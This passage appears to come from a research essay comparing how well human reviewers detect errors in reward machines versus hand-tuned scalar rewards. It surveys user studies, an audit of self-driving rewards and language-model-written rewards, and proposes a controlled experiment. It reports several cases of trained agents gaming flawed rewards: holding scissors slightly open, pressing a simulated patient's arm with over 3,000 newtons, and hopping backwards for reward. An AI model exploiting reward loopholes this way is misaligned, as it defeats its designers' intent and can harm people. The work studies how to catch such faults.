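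Readers also misunderstand "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who talked aloud thought that p U q could be true even if q never happened. A reader who makes this mistake with ¬office U coffee will believe that a robot can satisfy the formula by staying out of the office and never fetching coffee. Others assume that p has to become false when q becomes true, which the formula doesn't require. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the reader a choice between an option in which only q changes and one in which p also becomes false.

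The surveys on finite runs also show how the error rate depends on the task:

| Group | Matching a run to a formula | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a specialist course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at the symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, before a lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

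Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the groups didn't all answer the same questions and the beginners were asked only about ordinary infinite runs. The researchers had higher error rates than the specialist students, perhaps because they were under time pressure and weren't given an introduction to the finite version. But in every group, people made the fewest mistakes when judging a single run and the most when writing a formula.

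The gap between reading and writing gives some support to formal review, because a reviewer may understand a specification better than the person who wrote it. The first two studies weaken this support, since a reviewer can translate every clause correctly and still fail to see what the clauses permit together.

By 2024, several of the same researchers had released an online tutor that targets these misconceptions. The tutor creates wrong answers by changing a formula to match a known misconception, for example by deleting a G ("always") (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025, *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*). If a learner picks one, the tutor shows a run on which the right and wrong formulas differ. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 percent of them wrong. The missing "always" accounted for the largest share of errors.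 Prasad and colleagues don't compare these learners with people who studied another way, so the figures can't show how much the tutor helps.

### How much of this applies to reward machines?

These results show that formal precision alone doesn't make a specification easy to check. They are less informative about how well people would check a reward machine.

The participants read formulas, text and decision trees, but no state diagrams. Decision trees are also drawn with boxes and arrows, but they classify a run through a series of tests rather than showing how it moves from one state to the next. Parac and colleagues describe each state of a reward machine as encoding the agent's progress towards its goal, so a reader can track progress that a formula leaves implicit.

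An explicit automaton could make some errors easier to see. The correct automaton for "exactly once" has an arrow on "coffee" from the state "one visit" to a rejecting state. The automaton for the mistaken formula also has three states, which we can call "no visit yet", "at the machine" and "has left". Another coffee visit leads from "has left" back to "at the machine", and the robot can then leave again. A reader who follows the arrows will find that no number of visits leads to failure. The missing "always" should also be visible, because only the first state would have an arrow for breaking a decoration.

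That is an argument from two examples, and experiments would be better evidence. The earlier studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed used Z or linear temporal logic, and no user study of reward machines appears to have been published. But software engineers have drawn state diagrams for decades, so their literature may include relevant experiments. The simplest direct test would be to add state diagrams to the capture-the-flag study as a fourth format.

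Participants also had to decide whether every plan allowed by the specification would win, which is not the question that matters for gaming. An agent trained on a reward machine looks for the plan with the highest return, so a bad plan does no harm if a good one has a higher return. For example, the reward machine for the coffee task without decoration arrows is invalid by the standard of these studies, because a run that breaks a decoration can still complete the task. But on a map where the shortest route passes no decorations, the best policy breaks none.

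Looking only for the plan that earns the most reward doesn't always make the reviewer's job easier, since finding it requires a map, the reward values and the discount factor. If all successful runs earn the same reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a good one, and the reviewer still has to consider every plan. In Bacchiani's FrozenLake experiment, for example, two routes earned equal reward and training determined which one the agent took.

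In other respects, the studies were easier than real review. Researchers gave participants the exact conditions for winning, whereas someone reviewing a reward has to work out what the designer wants, including what nobody has written down. The grids were also small, and the red players stood still.

A descriptive proposition name such as "office" is easier to read than a pair of coordinate ranges, but it could also mislead a reviewer. Siu and colleagues report that when Z specifications referred to real-world things, Vinter's participants reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. A reviewer who sees the proposition "coffee" may likewise assume that the robot has a full cup and miss the loose definition that lets it deliver an empty one.

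Neither validation study included a scalar reward, so their results don't establish whether people would have done better or worse with one. An accuracy of 65 percent is poor for a safety check, but it could still be higher than reviewers achieve with hand-tuned weights.

### The reply from defenders of legibility

People who consider reward machines legible can accept all these results and argue that the conditions were unfavourable, and that reviewers might do better with smaller specifications, better training or narrower questions. Siu told MIT News that the findings are not a reason to abandon formal specifications, and called for more work on how to present them and how people use them.

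The specifications in the first study had between 17 and 49 symbols, and those in the second had between 43 and 97. The formula for the coffee task has nine, not counting brackets, so it is reasonable to expect people to do better on it, although neither study found that complexity significantly affected accuracy. The first did find a slight trend toward lower accuracy on more complex specifications. Even if very small machines are easy to check, this helps only with tasks that fit in one. A machine may also be small because its designer left out states by mistake, and the reviewer would then need to notice that they are missing.

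Most participants were also beginners, while a company would presumably ask trained engineers to review a robot's reward. The students on the specialist course made far fewer errors than the beginners, and Vinter's work on Z found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. But someone who can read a logic may still miss a flaw in what it allows. Formal methods experts often use software to check specifications, so they get little practice doing it by hand. In the first study, they were also overconfident. Siu and colleagues suggest that experience in auditing or quality assurance may be more useful, because it involves looking for ways to break rules. Nobody in either study received that kind of training, so the suggestion is untested.

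The suggestion about narrower questions has the best indirect support. Instead of asking whether the whole machine is right, a reviewer can ask what should happen when a particular event occurs in a particular state. For the coffee machine without decoration arrows, this produces six cases:

| State | Coffee | Office | Decoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | Moves to u₁ | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
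| u₁ (has coffee) | Nothing happens | Task complete, pays 1 | Nothing happens |

A reviewer who checks each cell has to decide twice whether breaking a decoration should have no effect. The reviewer doesn't have to imagine every possible run, which seems to be where participants in the validation studies struggled. The surveys by Greenman and colleagues support this, since the specialist students made errors on only 2 or 3 percent of the questions about a single run. But those were yes-or-no questions about formulas, so they don't show how well people would check a table like this one.

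Some tools already organise checking this way. *Visual Designing and Debugging of Deterministic Finite-State Machines in FSM* (Morazán, Schappel and Mahashabde, 2020) describes one built for students of automata theory. A student gives each state a condition that should be true whenever the machine is in that state, and the tool shows after every transition whether the condition holds. For u₁, the condition might be "the cup contains coffee". If a test run reaches u₁ with an empty cup, the mistake is visible at that step, provided the test can inspect the cup independently of the labelling function.

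*ARM-FM* also breaks the review into smaller questions. Its reviewer, a language model, is told to check whether each event is a meaningful condition and not just an action, whether any edge cases are missing, and whether setbacks are penalized or at least earn no reward. A person could use the same checklist.

Siu and colleagues instead propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. A person who has to choose can't simply approve whatever is on the screen. This could suit a designer who has two versions of a machine, but it assumes that at least one is right.

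Reviewers who answer narrow questions can still miss errors that depend on how several transitions combine. In the machine that lets an agent earn the coffee bonus again after every spill, each transition looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer could approve them all. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to track the reward through the whole loop or use software to search for it.

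## Are errors easier to catch in an automaton than in a hand-tuned scalar reward?

In the capture-the-flag study, people judged formal specifications correctly 45 percent of the time. That result counts against automata only if people do better with scalar rewards, but no published study appears to have given reviewers both formats. The evidence on scalar rewards comes from an audit of published reward functions, experiments in which people chose or tuned rewards, and tests of rewards written by language models.

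### Faults in published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten closely and wrote to their authors for missing details. They propose eight checks for any reward function. Failing one of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning sign.

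| Check | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for habits that usually go with good driving, instead of for outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it prefer a run that people agree is worse? | 7 of 9 prefer crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenage driver causes |
| Do trained agents exploit it? | No blatant case, but one racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
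| Does it omit an outcome that matters? | No count; leaving out passenger comfort, for example, permits harsh acceleration |
| Does it include the same outcome twice? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repairs, for example, overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by watching agents learn? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

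For the second check, Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and another that stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for moving fully into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and crashes earns

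500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501.

The parked car earns 0, and a completed trip earns 1,003. The reward therefore prefers the crash to staying parked.

A larger collision penalty would reverse this preference, but the size needed depends on the route. A penalty of just over 501 is enough here, while a two-kilometre route needs more than 1,001. To make driving worthwhile only if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the designer would have to set the penalty at about ten million.

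The two rewards that passed the second check failed the third. One of them, for a car turning at an intersection, looks reasonable on the page. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. A successful turn takes about 20 steps and earns 0.8, a crash halfway through earns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out after 100 steps earns −1. If a share p of attempts succeed, driving is worth the same as waiting when

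0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83. The reward therefore favours driving even for a car that crashes on nearly one attempt in six.

These calculations ignore discounting and depend on assumed routes and speeds. Other assumptions would change the numbers but are unlikely to close gaps this large. The audit shows that serious faults get published, but not how often a reviewer who looks for faults will find them. It also shows that faults in scalar rewards can be easy to find, since three imagined runs and a little arithmetic exposed a fault in all nine without training an agent.

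Most readers of the papers couldn't have done that arithmetic, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. For six of the papers, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors for the discount factor, and CARLA's lead author could only say that he suspected it was 0.99.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their process started with a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, and adjusted the weights or terms until the agent behaved acceptably. This removes faults that show up during tuning, which Knox and colleagues suggest is why they found no blatant loopholes, but it leaves faults that appear only with another algorithm, on another road or after more training. They also suspect that designers usually train longer after settling on a reward, which would give the final agent more time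 to find a loophole than earlier agents had.

Booth and colleagues studied this practice experimentally in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and attributed bad rewards to overfitting and invalid task specifications. One of their test environments was Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Practitioners struggled to write good rewards even for this small world, according to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025).

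A designer has only four numbers to choose, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. It is natural to rank the four conditions from best to worst and give the better ones higher rewards. Suppose the designer gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry only, and 0 whenever the agent is thirsty. Suppose also that the food is three moves from the water and that thirst returns after ten steps, the average. An agent that fetches food spends roughly three steps walking there hungry, seven eating, and four thirsty while it goes back and drinks. Per step it earns

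(3 × 0.8 + 7 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 14 ≈ 0.67.

An agent that never leaves the water is thirsty for one step in eleven and earns 10 × 0.8 / 11, or about 0.73, so it scores higher than the first agent without ever eating. If the designer lowers the 0.8 to 0.5, the first agent earns 0.61 and the one that stays at the water earns only 0.45. Both rewards rank the four conditions in the same order, so a reviewer who checks only that order will approve the bad reward as well as the good one.

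### Comparing a reward with someone's preferences

Muslimani and colleagues propose a tool for such cases, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs from best to worst, and a program ranks the same runs by the reward they earn. If neither ranking has ties, the coefficient is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the paper's example, a car receives a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option succeeds 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

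To test the tool, the researchers asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Many of the rewards were ones people had written for Booth and colleagues. Participants could always see an expert's ranking of 12 runs, with video clips. Given only this and the two reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the coefficient they did so 93 percent of the time, and with a chart as well, 95 percent. Without the coefficient, six of the 11 did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes.

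The improvement partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. They generated the "expert" ranking from the same performance measure that decided which reward was better, so the ranking behind the coefficient was correct by construction, which a real designer's ranking might not be.

The 65 percent matches the accuracy in Hurley and colleagues' study of formal specifications, where guessing would also score 50 percent. The comparison is rough, because choosing the better of two rewards differs from deciding whether one specification is sound. Still, these results don't suggest that scalar rewards are easier to review. The people reading the rewards were practitioners with only a handful of numbers to consider, and they did no better than the specification readers, most of whom were beginners.

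Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also received the coefficient after each change.

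| | Without the coefficient (5 people) | With the coefficient (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad by agents trained on the final reward | 20% (standard error 20 points) | 63% (standard error 18 points) |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The first group's success rates averaged 20 percent, and five rates can have that mean and the reported standard error only if one is close to 100 percent and the other four are close to zero. So four of the five specialists, after dozens of adjustments and with the relevant comparisons on their screens, produced rewards that trained agents to land almost none of the time. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with so few people, one different outcome could have made it non-significant. People who had the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload.

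Low landing rates don't prove that agents gamed these rewards, since a reward can also be too hard to learn from. The experiment assumes that the eight terms cover everything the designer wants, so it can't show whether people would notice a missing term.

The coefficient needs only runs and their rewards, so it works equally well for a reward machine. For the coffee reward machine without decoration arrows, a designer who would rather go without coffee than lose a decoration ranks a clean delivery first, no delivery second and a delivery that breaks a decoration last. With a discount factor of 0.9, the machine gives these runs returns of 0.25, 0 and 0.39. Only one of the three pairs is in the right order, so the coefficient is −0.33. Without the run that breaks a decoration, the coefficient is 1. A reviewer can therefore trust a high score only to the extent that the sampled runs include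 the behaviour an agent will discover.

### Rewards that language models write

Language models now write many scalar rewards as program code. Eureka, a widely used system, has a model propose several rewards, trains an agent on each, and asks the model to revise the best one. URDP adds a statistical search over the reward's weights. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined rewards from both systems on 20 tasks in which simulated robot hands manipulate objects. They found that 10.4 percent of Eureka's rewards and 4.7 percent of URDP's led agents to earn high reward while failing the task. More than twice as many, 21.2 percent for Eureka and 12.6 percent for URDP, gave agents no useful signal.

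Yang and colleagues were measuring competitors of their own method, and the rates depend on how they classified failures. The rates also cover all the rewards the two systems generated. Both discard poor candidates after training, so the rate is presumably lower among the rewards they select.

In one task, two robot hands have to open a pair of scissors. The model had included a reward term for the scissors being open, and the agent learned to hold them slightly open and collect that reward at every step. The scalar reward is wrong in two ways, because it is given repeatedly and its condition is too loose. A reward machine's memory can fix the repetition by giving the reward only once. But if "open" is true as soon as the blades part, the machine would still count a slight gap as finishing the task.

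Researchers can find bad reward functions by scoring recorded runs, without training an agent. Yang and colleagues had people steer a real robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. They then paired every success with every failure on the same task and checked whether a reward function gave the success a higher average reward. Functions that a language model had written in a single attempt did so in only about 54 percent of pairs, barely better than chance.

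Watching a trained agent is not always a reliable way to catch errors in its reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared a benchmark's own scores with ratings from two of the paper's authors, who watched clips of agents trained on machine-written rewards and judged how fully each had completed its task. The ratings tracked the scores closely for simple manipulation tasks (correlation 0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). One policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A reviewer can't see force on video and has to think of measuring it.

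The benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling also had loopholes. The researchers hand-wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward as the best trained agents. The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both involved in the project. But the scripted policies prove that the loopholes exist, and this proof doesn't depend on the ratings.

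### Comparing the formats by type of error

Some errors are harder to see in an automaton, and others are harder to see in a hand-tuned scalar reward. In the table, "argument" includes calculations on small examples, and no entry is based on an experiment that gave people both formats.

| Error | Visible in a scalar reward | Visible in a reward machine | What needs a calculation or a run | Evidence |
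|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad trade-off between weights | The weights, but not how often each term pays | The reward on each arrow, but not how long or risky a route is | Total rewards of contrasting runs | Scalar: experiments with people. Machine: argument |
| Repeated payment | A term that pays whenever its condition holds | A loop of arrows with a positive total | Whether the agent can repeat the event cheaply | Scalar: trained agents, but no test of readers. Machine: argument |
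| Wrong order | Little, unless the state records earlier events | The sequence of arrows | Whether events can coincide in one step | Argument for both |
| Missing requirement | Nothing | Nothing | A run that breaks the rule, and a person who objects | Argument for both |
| Loose proposition | Often the condition itself, in the same code | Only its name | Labels compared with an independent measurement | Argument for both |
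| Faulty translation into reward | Nothing, if the discount factor is missing | Nothing, if the discount factor is missing | The trained policy's chance of success, and the best possible chance | Scalar: audit of papers. Machine: mathematical proof |

**Trade-offs between weights.** The intersection reward is also a reward machine. It has one unfinished state with three arrows: one to an accepting state, with a reward of 1; one to a rejecting state, with a reward of −10; and one back to itself, with a reward of −0.01. The diagram contains the same three numbers as the formula, so a reader of either has to do the calculation to find out that the reward tolerates a crash on one attempt in six.

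A designer who trusts the rejecting state to deter crashes may drop the −10 and the time penalty. Crashing and staying parked then both give a reward of 0, so any chance of success makes driving worthwhile, even if the car crashes 99 times in 100. For driving to be worthwhile only when the car crashes on fewer than one in 10,000 trips, the arrow to the rejecting state would need a reward of −9,999. A reviewer who sees the words "rejecting state" might be too confident that crashes are deterred.

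An automaton still helps with trade-offs if it leaves the designer fewer numbers to balance. An automaton that gives a reward only on completion has one reward value, whereas Lunar Lander's reward function has eight weights. The advantage shrinks as designers add milestone bonuses and step penalties to speed up learning.

Automata have their clearest advantage in catching errors in reward and event order. To find a repeated reward in a scalar reward function, the reader must know whether the environment lets the rewarded event happen again, which the code may not show. An automaton shows the repetition as a loop. Readers can still miss it, as with the spill arrow in the coffee machine, but the loop search described earlier would find it. No comparable search works on an arbitrary scalar reward without a model of the environment.

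To reward steps done in the right order, a designer using a scalar reward has to add variables to the state, such as "has coffee", and scatter conditions on them through the code. Each condition might look correct on its own even though together they enforce the wrong order. A diagram of the automaton puts the same variables in sequence, so a reader can compare it with a sentence describing the task.

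Neither an automaton nor a scalar reward shows a rule that its author forgot. Confirming that a rule is absent may be slightly easier in a scalar reward, where one penalty term can replace an arrow from every state, but the reader must think of the rule first. To help with this, Knox and colleagues list outcomes that matter in driving, including fuel use, wear on the vehicle and effects on pedestrians. A reader can check either format against such a list without relying on the designer's memory.

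Loose propositions may be easier to catch in a scalar reward than in an automaton, because the condition and its reward are often in the same few lines of code. A reviewer who reads "add 1 if the blade angle exceeds 2 degrees" can object to the 2 degrees at once. An automaton diagram shows only the word "open", and the 2-degree threshold is in the labelling function, possibly in another file. The scalar reward loses this advantage if the reviewer reads the labelling function along with the diagram. If a trained model decides whether the scissors are open, the reviewer has no threshold to read in either format.

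**Translation into reward.** The discount factor that made the risky jump worthwhile appears in neither the reward code nor the diagram, and the audit of driving papers suggests that readers often don't have it. After training, a reviewer can still check the agent against the formula or accepting state. A hand-tuned weighted sum has no separate standard to check against unless its designer writes one. Even then, readers need the total reward to compare with that standard, and only three of the eight driving papers that Knox and colleagues checked for total reward reported it.

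### An experiment that would compare them directly

Answering this question requires an experiment in which reviewers look for known errors in both formats. Researchers would write a correct reward machine and a correct scalar reward for each of several tasks, then plant the same error in a copy of each. The errors count as the same if they lead a well-trained agent to the same bad behaviour, which the researchers can confirm by exact calculation on small tasks. They would randomly assign each reviewer to one format and give everyone the map, the discount factor, the code that defines each condition and the same amount of time.

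About half of the rewards should be correct, and some of those should look suspicious, like the shaped coffee machine that gives a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration. Reviewers would say whether each reward has an error and, if so, point to it and describe what an agent would do. A detection would count only if the explanation is right, so lucky guesses would earn no credit.

Detection rates mean little without false alarm rates, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. A simple score subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate. A reviewer who flags 70 percent of the faulty rewards and 20 percent of the correct ones scores 50 points, and one who rejects everything scores 0. The researchers should also report both rates, since a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

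A reviewer can spot a requirement missing from the reward by comparing it with the task description if the description says "never break a decoration", but can't fairly be expected to object if the description doesn't mention decorations. One solution is to show half of the reviewers in each group the written rule and the other half only a photograph of an office with vases on the floor. The difference between the two halves' results would measure how much of the difficulty is in reading the reward and how much is in thinking of the rule.

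Such a study needs more people than the experiments with 11 practitioners. Suppose reviewers catch a given type of error 50 percent of the time in one format and 65 percent in the other. With one such item per reviewer, the usual formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level gives

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167 reviewers per format.

If the rates are 50 and 80 percent, 36 per format are enough. A first study could therefore look for large differences in how often reviewers catch repeated rewards and steps in the wrong order, where automata should do best, and loosely defined propositions, where they might do worst.

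Reviewers in practice also have tools, so a second round could give the automaton group software that lists rewarded loops and overlapping guards, and give both groups the alignment coefficient. It should also include errors that designers made on their own, because researchers who plant errors tend to choose ones they already know how to describe. The researchers could also train agents on every reward that reviewers approved, because reviewers might miss more errors in one format but fewer that an agent can exploit, and detection rates alone wouldn't show this.
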